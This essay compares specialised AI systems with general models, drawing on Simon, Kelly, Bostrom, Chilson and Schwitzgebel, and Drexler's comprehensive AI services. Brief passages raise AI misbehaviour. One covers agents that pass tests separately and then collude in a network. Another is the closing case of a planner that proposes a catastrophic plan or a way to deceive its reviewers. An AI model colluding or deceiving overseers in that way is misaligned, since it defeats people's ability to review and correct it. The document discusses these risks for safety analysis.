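# Many specialised AI systems or general minds: the debate and what it assumes about cognition

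## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in how much they can do. A chess engine only plays chess. A large language model, a network that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a tax rule. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will mainly consist of many systems that each do a narrow job or of systems that can do or learn almost anything a person can. The disagreement is partly about engineering and cost, but also about cognition, because each side relies on some view of whether thinking divides into separable parts, whether one ability underlies many skills, and whether being good at one thing makes a system worse at another.

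A single general model that has a search tool and can run code could prepare an analysis of a company's finances by itself. It would find the company's filings, pick out the revenue and net income, work out the trends and write the text. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how the same job could be divided among several agents (AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal). Agent A, the orchestrator, splits the job and assigns the pieces. Agent B searches for market news and filings. Agent C, a specialist in reading documents, extracts the figures, and Agent D runs code on them to find trends. Agent A then combines the results in a summary. The client might receive the same report either way, but no single agent in the team could produce it alone.

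### Three separate questions

The single model and the team differ in three ways that arguments about the future of AI often conflate. They differ in breadth (how many kinds of task a system can handle), internal structure (whether a system has parts that each do a particular job), and number (whether one system or many do the work). Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A general model can have specialised parts. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point to models that use only some of their parameters, the numerical values learned in training, to process each input. One common design of this kind is called a mixture of experts. Goldfeder and colleagues count such models as evidence for specialisation because they attribute the models' best performance to it. They may be right about how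 the models work internally, but the user still has one model that does many unrelated things, so this evidence doesn't count against a prediction of general models.

A thousand copies of one general model are many systems, but not specialised ones. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a group may be copies of a single base model. If agents A to D are all such copies, their division of labour comes from their instructions and tools, which let B search and D run code. C could do D's work if it were given D's tools and instructions, whereas a program that can only parse documents could not. But copies that start out identical can become specialists in practice, because the software that developers wrap around a model (its "scaffolding") usually improves performance in one domain and may reduce it in others.

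Narrow systems can have specialised parts too. A chess engine may keep its library of openings separate from the routine that searches ahead through possible moves, but it can still only play chess.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish a model from the system that developers build around it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and other components. ChatGPT can therefore be counted as one product or as several models. Anyone who claims that the future belongs to "one system" or to "many" has to specify whether they are counting trained models, finished products, or networks of products.

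### Narrow and general

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote two of the best-known accounts of how narrow and general AI differ. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil described narrow AI as AI that "performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence", at human level or better. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observed that bats interpret sonar better than people do, that calculators beat people at arithmetic and that chess programs beat them at chess. He thought that further, more profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". Both writers distinguished narrow from general AI by the range of tasks a system can do, so a narrow system may still be far better at its job than any person. Kurzweil also expected narrow AI to become gradually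 less narrow as engineers combined multiple methods into intricate architectures, so he expected the path to general AI to include systems with many different parts.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, discuss these passages and reject the picture behind them, a single scale that runs from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. Every intelligence, they argue, is narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with no sharp break between the two. People cannot echolocate or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. This tells against a sharp line more than it tells against the distinction itself, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with people on almost any plausible measure. (Whether the word "general" fits even the human mind is a dispute of its own, in which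 Yann LeCun, a co-author of Goldfeder's paper, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have taken opposite sides.)

A *narrow* or *specialised system* is an AI system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of ranking web search results and classifying animal species. A *general model* is a single trained model that people use across many unrelated tasks. Some systems fall between the two. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of this kind to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Goldfeder and colleagues treat an earlier AlphaFold as the archetype of a specialised system. Both classifications are reasonable, because a system's breadth depends on which tasks one counts. AlphaFold 3 covers many of a structural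 biologist's tasks but almost none of a lawyer's.

Some researchers grade how general a system is instead of classing it as either "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised an earlier scheme for offering only those two labels. They proposed five levels, and a system at the highest level can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

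*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ in ways that matter here. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and working memory, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. OpenAI, which developed both models, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording doesn't require any one system to do most of the work, so a large enough set of narrow systems might qualify. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of definitions that count tasks, because a very large collection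 of narrow capabilities can come close to meeting such a definition without having what it was meant to capture.

Such a collection may be unable to take on a task that nobody prepared it for. *Breadth of competence* is how many kinds of task a system can already do well, and *breadth of learning* is how many kinds it can learn to do well, given time and data. A newborn child has almost no breadth of competence but great breadth of learning. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern what a system can do or what it can learn to do. They also sort them by scope, which may be anything at all, anything humans can do, or only the important part of either.

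The scores of Hendrycks and colleagues show that breadth of competence can increase greatly with no measured gain in a finished model's ability to store new information during use. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new information and retain it, although the total across all ten abilities more than doubled from one model to the other. OpenAI could still train another model, so a claim about breadth of learning should say whether the finished model or the training method that produced it does the learning. Tests do not always settle whether a system is learning. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* warns that a system with sufficiently broad initial training may only simulate learning, appearing to pick up a task quickly because its training data contained something very similar.

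*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. If practice at reading company filings also makes a model better at reading medical records, the transfer is positive, and a developer gains by training one model on both. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that this tends to happen when tasks share an underlying structure. Transfer is negative when tasks compete for a network's limited capacity, or when the adjustments that help with one task undo those that help with another. Much of the disagreement between those who expect specialists and those who expect general models is about which effect is larger, over which tasks, and whether this changes as models grow. A developer who encounters negative transfer can train two separate models, or one model whose parts share less. The second option keeps a single general system but makes its parts more specialised.

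### Simon's two watchmakers

A *module* is a part of a mind or network that does a particular job and depends little on what the other parts are doing. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon made "depends little" more precise in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon described this with a matrix, a table in which each entry gives the rate at which heat flows between two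 cubicles per degree of difference. When each room's cubicles are listed together, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or very small. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it is affected only by the overall temperatures of the other rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

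Simon used a parable to explain why complex things would be built this way. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers constantly interrupt them by telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

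If the chance of an interruption while a part is being added is *p*, the chance of adding *n* parts without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, Tempus, who needs an unbroken run of 1,000 parts, succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Hora needs runs of only ten, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. He has to complete 111 units for each watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but this adds little work. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long. That is somewhat too high, because Simon counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts. Counting every part that each man handles gives roughly 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,200 for Hora, a ratio of about two thousand. Hora is still far faster, and Simon himself did not want biologists to take the figure literally.

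The parable shows that where unfinished work is fragile, systems assembled from stable intermediate parts appear much sooner than systems of the same size without them. Simon wrote that among possible complex forms, hierarchies are the ones that "have the time to evolve". The parable supports working in stable stages, whether the work is done by a team of agents or a single general model. If Agent D makes a mistake in its calculations, Agent A can ask for them again and keep the filings that B found and the figures that C extracted. A single general model can also save and check its intermediate results.

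The argument is much weaker for the inside of a neural network. Developers start with the whole network in place rather than adding parts one at a time, and training then repeatedly adjusts the strengths of its connections to reduce its errors, as Bengio and colleagues describe. If a power cut interrupts training, developers can resume from the last saved copy. Every stage is in effect a stable intermediate form, whether or not the network has separable parts, so modules don't give a network the particular advantage that made Hora rich.

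Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but if each dial clicks at the right setting, about five hundred are enough. Training a network provides a similar signal by indicating, for each connection, which small change would reduce the error. Training can make progress even though the best strength for one connection, unlike the right setting of a dial, generally depends on many others.

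Trained networks may still have modules. Negative transfer might produce them, for example, or a designer might impose them. But Simon's watchmaker parable gives no reason to expect them, so researchers have to look. Simon also cautioned that complex systems that are not hierarchic may to a considerable extent escape human observation and understanding, so the world may seem more modular than it is.

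### What turns on the answer

The most immediate consequence is for testing. If AGI arrives as one system from one institution, its developers can in principle measure what it can do, check whether it pursues the aims they intended, and add safeguards before release. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most current safety methods assume this case. A network of agents is harder to test, because Agents A to D might each pass every test separately and still coordinate badly, or collude, once they work together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole is. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore also test groups, and watch for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. Even a single system is harder to test if it is general, because an examiner can test a narrow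 system on the job it does but can only sample the tasks of a general model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that excellent results on one type of task do not justify assumptions about the rest.

The distribution of power also depends on the answer, as well as on who controls the models and the orchestrator. One general system controlled by one company suggests concentration, while the alternative that Tomašev and colleagues sketch is a decentralised economy of agents. But many agents can still have few owners. If a thousand firms rent copies of the same model, the company that controls the model can change its behaviour or its price for all of them at once. A single firm could also own every specialist in a network.

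The definition of AGI also affects forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds several definitions in use. Some concern economically valuable work. Another, "top human-expert dominating AI", requires systems that equal or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A collection of narrow systems could conceivably meet an economic definition even if none of them could learn a new profession, so two forecasters who name dates ten years apart may expect the same events. There may also be no clear moment when AGI arrives if general capability first belongs to a network of agents, none of which has it alone (what Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI). In that case, it would make more sense to forecast how quickly groups of agents will become able to complete a wider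 range of tasks than to name the year of the first AGI.

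## Kevin Kelly's taxonomy of minds and the argument from trade-offs

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, has argued for almost two decades that AI will consist of many different kinds of mind. He made his original argument in *A Taxonomy of Minds* (2007), a post on his blog, The Technium. He wondered how visitors to an alien planet would describe intelligences greater than their own, and suggested preparing by classifying animal minds, machine minds and possible minds, including the transhuman (more than human) minds of science fiction. He assumed that "trade offs rule" even among powerful minds. No mind could do everything perfectly well, so a mind that was better in some ways had to be worse in others, and different kinds of mind would reflect different trade-offs.

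The post lists 29 entries in no particular order. Kelly warned that some were examples, some were classes and some might contradict each other. They are easier to follow when grouped by which feature of a mind they vary.

| What varies | Examples from Kelly's list |
|---|---|
| Speed | A very fast human mind; a very slow mind spread over a large distance |
| Power to change itself or build better minds | A mind that can work on its own source code; a mind that can create a greater mind |
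| Self-awareness | General intelligence without self-awareness; self-awareness without general intelligence |
| Number of component minds | A global mind made of simple brains; hive minds made of capable ones |
| Merger with living things | A cyborg, half human and half machine; a symbiont, half animal and half machine |
| Memory and knowledge | A mind based on vast storage; a mind with access to all known facts |
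| Job | A mind that specialises in prediction; a "guardian angel" that improves one person's mind |
| Physical basis | A mind that uses quantum computing; the smallest possible mind |

These categories overlap, since one system could run fast, edit its own code and use a quantum computer. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called Kelly's taxonomy "really just a list". The taxonomy also provides little support for the premise about trade-offs, because most entries name an advantage without a drawback. Kelly doesn't say, for example, what a mind loses when it gains access to its source code. A few entries describe minds that lack something, such as the logic machine without emotion, but he gives no reason to think that the lack makes their strengths possible. He also didn't use the premise to rule out general minds. He expected people to build many specialised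 intelligences and many general ones, some of them superior to the human mind in many ways.

### From kinds of mind to parts of minds

In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences* (2008), Kelly pictured possible minds on a hilly landscape, where each hill is a type of intelligence and a mind stands higher the better it suits that type. A mind that improves in small steps may get stuck at the top of a low hill, even if a higher one is nearby, because every further step leads down. Here the trade-off is between excelling at something now and being able to change later, and Kelly thought some less perfect minds might be more nimble.

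He also sorted minds by whether they can imagine a greater mind, design one, or start a chain in which each mind designs a greater successor. After conversations with George Dyson, a historian of technology, he added a kind of mind that can't design a greater one but can build a platform on which one emerges. He and Dyson believed this was happening with the web and Google. Kelly admitted that nobody knows whether the landscape is smooth or rugged. Even if it is rugged, AI developers are less likely than an evolving species to stay on a low hill. Training improves a network in small steps, but developers who get stuck can start again with a different design.

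*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) was Kelly's reply to people who expected AI to surpass and perhaps replace humanity. He made five claims:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call an AI "smarter than humans".
2. People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. Intelligence cannot grow without limit.
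5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

The last three claims concern how far and how fast AI can advance. Kelly noted, for example, that all universal computers are equivalent in theory only if they have unlimited memory and time, so the same process may run far too slowly on real hardware to be useful. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new. Both points apply equally to one general system and to many narrow ones.

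The second claim relies on trade-offs. Kelly compared a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things acceptably but none very well, and asserted that a general-purpose unit cannot outperform specialised ones. He also pointed out that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

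This analogy is weaker for software. A machine that can lift heavy loads needs a heavy frame, which slows it down. Connecting a calculator to a language model takes some storage, and the model must call it at the right times, but this need not make the model worse at translation. Abilities that share one trained network may compete more directly. Whether they do depends on transfer between them, and Kelly offered no measurements of it.

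By 2017, Kelly's forecast had also become stronger. He expected hundreds of new "species of thinking", none of them general-purpose. His revised list of possible minds still included a general problem-solver without self-awareness, but no longer included the 2007 entry for a mind with both general intelligence and self-awareness. The omission may mean little, since he called the list incomplete. He ended the essay by conceding that he could be wrong.

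Kelly's later forecasts leave more room for broad systems. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), written in late 2024, he predicted that commercial AIs would become complicated systems containing dozens of types of artificial intelligence, while hundreds of other AIs would do specialised jobs such as driving cars or diagnosing illness. Such a commercial system could handle a broad range of tasks using specialised parts.

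He then tried to identify the parts in *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025), for which he asked ChatGPT to help him draw up a table of the elements of thought. It suggested 49. Each column is a family, such as perception or reasoning, and the rows follow the stages of a cycle of thought from sensing to reflection. Colours show whether engineers can already produce an element robustly, can make it work with extra support, or have only promising research. Kelly suspected that many of the elements were less distinct than they appear in the table and that many others were missing.

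The table is weak support for Kelly's conclusion that intelligence is clearly a compound of many dimensions, because a language model asked for the elements of cognition will list some whether or not the mind divides that way. The elements are also not modules in Simon's sense, which are parts of a nearly decomposable system and interact only weakly, because Kelly wrote that each element needs its neighbours in the cycle as part of its identity.

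*Three Modes of Cognition* (2026) reduces the scheme to three broad classes, which Kelly thinks could together make something like human intelligence. *Knowledge reasoning* comes from reading, and he judged that large language models already greatly exceed people at it. *World sense* is an understanding of how physical objects behave, which a self-driving car needs. *Continuous learning* is the ability to keep improving on the job, which he said current AI lacks. He argued that developers have not yet supplied all three modes and that many jobs don't need them all, but not that a system strong in one must be weak in the others. In 2017 he thought trade-offs would prevent general AI, but by 2026 he was describing missing abilities that developers might add.

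### Classifying by ability, mechanism or origin

The computer scientist Aaron Sloman had proposed a more systematic approach in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984). The science writer Philip Ball quotes it at length in *The Book of Minds* (2022). Sloman wanted researchers to classify minds first by what they can and can't do, and then to work out which mechanisms give them those abilities. According to Yampolskiy, the properties Sloman considered include whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether it is reprogrammable and whether it can model others. Sloman rejected both a smooth continuum and a single boundary between things with and without minds, and expected to find many discontinuities.

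In later work, Sloman distinguished the space of possible designs from the space of "niches", or sets of requirements a design might have to meet. He expected comparisons between designs to reveal trade-offs along several dimensions, not one right architecture. This makes Kelly's premise more precise, because a design is good or bad only relative to some set of requirements. Breadth can be one of those requirements, so a household that wants help with whatever comes up may do better with a general model than with any specialist, even if a specialist exists for each task.

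In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett classified creatures by how they find good courses of action. *Darwinian* creatures have designs fixed at birth, which natural selection tests. *Skinnerian* creatures try actions and repeat those that bring rewards. *Popperian* creatures first test actions against information they hold about the world, so that a bad idea can fail without killing them. *Gregorian* creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith summarises the idea in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018).

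Dennett arranged these kinds as the floors of a tower. People are Popperian, but they also learn from rewards and inherit some fixed behaviour. A new method of learning can therefore widen what a creature can do without replacing the older methods. This differs from Kelly's trade-offs. Godfrey-Smith checked part of this picture against a review of learning in invertebrates. All the groups known to learn by trial and error could also learn to predict one event from another, as Pavlov's dogs did, but some groups were known to do only the second. Learning by trial and error probably evolved several times on separate branches, so the history is a tree with some tower-like sequences. The evidence is provisional because researchers may have missed an ability in some animals. It also does not show that a creature can add a method of learning without further demands on its body, since it still needs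 a nervous system that can support the method.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in where their advantage comes from. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a *speed superintelligence* as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a *quality superintelligence* as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves when members are added or better organised.

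Kelly's very fast human mind and his hive minds resemble two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, speed and collective. But Bostrom's forms are all ways of being broadly superior, so they don't separate broad systems from narrow ones. Speed and quality describe a system's ability, while "collective" describes how it is put together, and a collective can be general even if its members are not.

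Yampolskiy classifies minds by all three principles. He treats every mind as a computer program, which can be written as a binary number, and sorts minds by origin (copied from an existing mind, evolved or designed), knowledge, physical or virtual body, goals and the problems they can solve. He also proves that there are infinitely many possible minds, because one can copy a mind whose favourite number is *N*, change the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1, and repeat. We can infer little about the future of AI from the size of this space, because minds that differ only in their favourite number would be useful for the same jobs, so nobody would have a practical reason to build more than one.

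A gain in one ability does not always have to come at the expense of another, because a greater ability sometimes includes a lesser one. Yampolskiy sorts minds by the problems they can solve, using two classes from computer science. P contains problems that computers can solve efficiently. The NP-complete problems include many hard scheduling puzzles, and nobody knows an efficient method for solving them. A mind that could solve NP-complete problems efficiently could also solve everything in P efficiently, because every problem in P can be translated into an NP-complete one.

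### Three systems and three abilities

Kelly's first claim was that "smarter than humans" is meaningless if intelligence has many dimensions. The scientist Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, pictured such a space with one axis for each ability and one point for each intelligence. A simple case has three systems and three abilities, with invented scores:

| System | Translation | Programming | Route planning |
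|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 6 |

Whether A or B is better depends on how much each ability counts. If all three count equally, B wins with an average of 5.7 to A's 4.7. If translation counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, A wins by 6.4 to 5.0. Without a reason to prefer one set of weights, nobody can rank A and B. But C is ahead of both on every ability, so it comes first whatever the weights. Many dimensions can make some minds impossible to rank, but they don't rule out a mind that is best at everything.

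A fixed budget does rule it out, at least in the simplest case. Suppose that each point costs one unit of training, and that a developer has 12 units. A specialist in translation can score 12, 0 and 0, while a generalist that divides its training equally scores 4 on each ability. No system with this budget can beat another that uses all of it on every ability, because its scores would have to add up to more than 12. Kelly's maxim that "You cannot optimize every dimension" is true here. (The No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning, is sometimes put to similar use.)

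Budgets grow, however, and a later generalist with 60 units scores 20 on each ability, which beats every older specialist's 12 in its own field. With *n* abilities and an old budget of *B*, the generalist needs more than *n* × *B* units to do this, or more than 36 in the example. The 60-unit generalist still loses to a new translation specialist, which can put all 60 units into translation and score 60. People who compare a new general model with an older specialist may conclude that specialisation no longer helps, when the general model won because it had more resources.

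Positive transfer reduces the generalist's disadvantage. Suppose that each unit spent on one ability also adds half a point to each of the other two. A generalist with 12 units then scores 8 on each ability instead of 4, and it needs only a little more than 18 units to overtake the original specialists. With an equal budget, the specialist still scores higher in its own field as long as further practice there helps.

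Even this advantage can disappear if practice stops helping. Suppose translation training stops helping after 8 units because good examples have run out, and the same limit applies to the other two abilities. A system that practises only translation then scores 8, even with a budget of 60. A generalist can spend 8 units on each ability and score 16 on all three, with 8 points from direct practice and 8 from transfer. A developer who wanted only the best translator would then have a reason to train a general model. The trade-off argument therefore depends on how resources, practice and transfer affect real systems, which developers have to measure.

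### Outperforming people

Kelly's case against superhuman AI can't rest only on competition between equally well-resourced systems, because it compares AI with people, whose abilities don't grow with a developer's budget. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, also argues that a superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true, because it only has to outperform people and doesn't have to resemble a human mind or be unlimited.

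The Princeton CITP reply uses baseball to show how this could happen. Playing centre field is multidimensional because it requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is still far better at it than the blogger who wrote the reply, because each of them is better at every one of these skills. The blogger leaves open whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of separate capabilities. If it is, the blogger expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

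This answers Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but a reader commented below the post that people know roughly which skills make a good centre fielder and can measure them, whereas nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. The length of that list affects how likely one mind is to lead on everything in it. If two systems are equally likely to lead on each ability, and the abilities are unrelated, the chance that one of them leads on all *n* is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is one in four for three abilities and one in 512 for ten. The chance is much higher if strength in one ability tends to go with strength in the others, so a general factor would make it more likely that one mind is better than another across the board.

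### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept many of Kelly's objections to a single scale, but draw a more moderate conclusion about generality. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, but no neutral formula turns that range into a single number. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally plausible one might give a very different score. The same problem applies to systems A and B above.

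The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term *savant systems* for AI systems that far exceed people in some areas and fall well short of them in others. She includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems are too broad to count as narrow AI, but they are not humanlike. To make one perform like a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks, developers would have to fix its weaknesses and "dumb down" its strengths. Schneider warns that people who expect humanlike AI to arrive before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

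Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such unfamiliar patterns of ability *strange intelligence*. Ability can be uneven even within a single task. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that classifiers in such cases respond consistently to image features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. Conversely, a high IQ score may indicate wider abilities in a person, but it doesn't establish them in an AI system.

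They also predict that savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. AI systems have different architectures from human brains, and limits in data and training make it unlikely that they will reproduce every human capacity. These are good reasons to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but they don't show that its weakest abilities will stay below human level. If a person scored 10 on each of three abilities and an AI system scored 60, 30 and 15, the system would be uneven but still ahead on all three. An argument for a lasting human advantage would need a reason why a particular ability will remain difficult for machines.

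Strange intelligence is compatible with both general models and specialists. Users of a general model with serious gaps have a reason to pass some tasks to a specialised system or a person. If developers fill those gaps by improving the model, fewer specialists will be worth building, even if the model's strengths remain as uneven as before.

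## Eric Drexler's proposal of comprehensive AI services

Kelly expected many kinds of AI because he thought every mind must make trade-offs. The economist Robin Hanson based a similar forecast on how technology usually improves. In 2008 he debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Hanson thought that a capable mind needs many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and he expected AI to improve as many groups added to these and traded with one another. Yudkowsky expected a few general insights into how thinking works to matter far more. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same basic design, yet only people have gone to the moon. He thought a program with the right design could learn most of what it needed by itself, and might then improve that design faster than anyone could follow.

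Yudkowsky and Hanson still disagreed in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that simple, general methods are enough. Hanson replied that simple methods had mastered many individual tasks before, and that a system able to do most human work might still need many such methods. The result fits both views, because a simple method had produced a system that could only play Go.

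### Services that make new services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that AI could become general and self-improving without any single system being either. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued against the common assumption that very advanced AI would be one agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo saw a parallel with nanotechnology, where Drexler had favoured precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves.

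A *service*, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. He uses translation as his main example, and it shows how a system can have broad knowledge and still do one bounded task. The system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It may need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but developers who train it for quality and speed reward it for using that knowledge only on the text it is given.

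The argument from single services to general capability has four steps:

1. If AI can gradually take over any human task, it can take over the tasks of AI research, because people do those too.
2. These tasks include writing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything.
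3. Better AI tools speed up research, which produces better tools. Progress can feed on itself in this way without any program modifying itself.
4. Once developers have automated the work of creating AI services, that work becomes a service too, and the range of services can grow to cover almost any task.

Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its deliveries and none exists. One service interprets the request and asks the hospital to clarify anything unclear. Others propose a design, build and test the system, and monitor it in use. The hospital gets a scheduler that cannot itself develop AI. Drexler called this arrangement *comprehensive AI services*, and wrote that "comprehensive" means effectively the same as "general" in AGI.

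These services can make agents, among other products. A customer may well want an agent to drive a car or care for a patient, and developers can limit it to that job. The services could also build a general agent with open-ended goals, and Drexler thought somebody would use them to do so unless others actively prevented it. But he expected powerful services to exist first, so that people could use them for defence. He also saw little practical reason to build a general agent, because customers pay for particular jobs and none of those jobs requires every ability.

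### Learning and competence

Drexler thought that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If an injury stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems. In people, learning and competence usually go together, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a system, release a fixed version, and train its replacement elsewhere.

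Self-driving cars show why this separation is useful. If a thousand cars each drive 40 hours a week, together they record 40,000 hours of experience in a week, which would take one driver about 19 years at the same rate. *N* cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost is also 1/*N*. The developer uses the pooled data to train a better version, tests it and sends it to every car, so no car has to learn while driving.

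The broad learning therefore happens in the development process, and each service it produces has only the competence it needs. For this reason, Drexler thought that general capability does not require a general agent. It does require a way to match each task to the right service, and he suggested that a system could do this by representing tasks and services as points in one mathematical space, with similar ones close together.

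A simplified version of the space has two dimensions, language and chemistry. A request to translate a chemistry paper might have the coordinates (0.8, 0.6). To compare it with a service, the system multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. A translation service at (1, 0) scores 0.8, a chemistry service at (0, 1) scores 0.6, and a service for translating technical texts at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, so the request goes to the third. Real spaces have tens to thousands of dimensions, whose meanings come from training rather than from a designer. If no service scores high enough, the request goes to the service that develops new ones, which takes longer.

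Drexler based his case for dividing the work on how knowledge is organised. Companies employ separate specialists in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations because each can learn the job without knowing much about the others, and even the manager of a chemical plant needs only a small part of the specialists' knowledge. In Simon's terms, Drexler claimed that the world's tasks are nearly decomposable. He also cited a 2017 mixture-of-experts translation network whose sub-networks specialised in different aspects of text during training. This is weaker support because one company trained all the sub-networks together as parts of one model.

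### Whether tasks can be divided

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide in this way, and used the essay he was writing as an example. His overall impression of Drexler's ideas drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and he revised it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding while another did the writing. A general AI could still have parts, but Ngo claimed that parts whose roles people specify, or can even understand, will perform worse than parts that a network develops for itself. He added that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and calling a system a collection of services would give no reason to think it safe.

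Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long summary of the report, raised a related objection with Drexler. Drexler replied that fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek need few direct links because of the nature of the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that the separation has more to do with human limits, since people divide work partly because nobody has time to learn everything. Both may be right about different cases, since Greek and celestial mechanics are easy to separate, but understanding an argument is hard to separate from explaining it.

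Even when work can be divided among services, an orchestrator has to choose and combine them for each new task. It would need broad knowledge of the world, and Ngo thought it would also have to follow complex plans over long periods. The orchestrator would then have the general intelligence that Drexler had removed from the individual services. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the orchestrator into bounded services too, in which case they would again disagree about how much the division would reduce performance. Ngo thought developers face a dilemma, because powerful services are individually hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

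Shah suggested dividing a long project between a planner, which thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a separate program, which carries out the next step. Both jobs are bounded, although together they could take on almost anything. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that limiting the planner's time doesn't limit what the plan does. A planner that spends an hour on curing cancer could still propose something catastrophic, or a way to deceive anyone who might object. The division gives people a chance to read the plan before it is carried out, but a firm in a hurry could skip the review.

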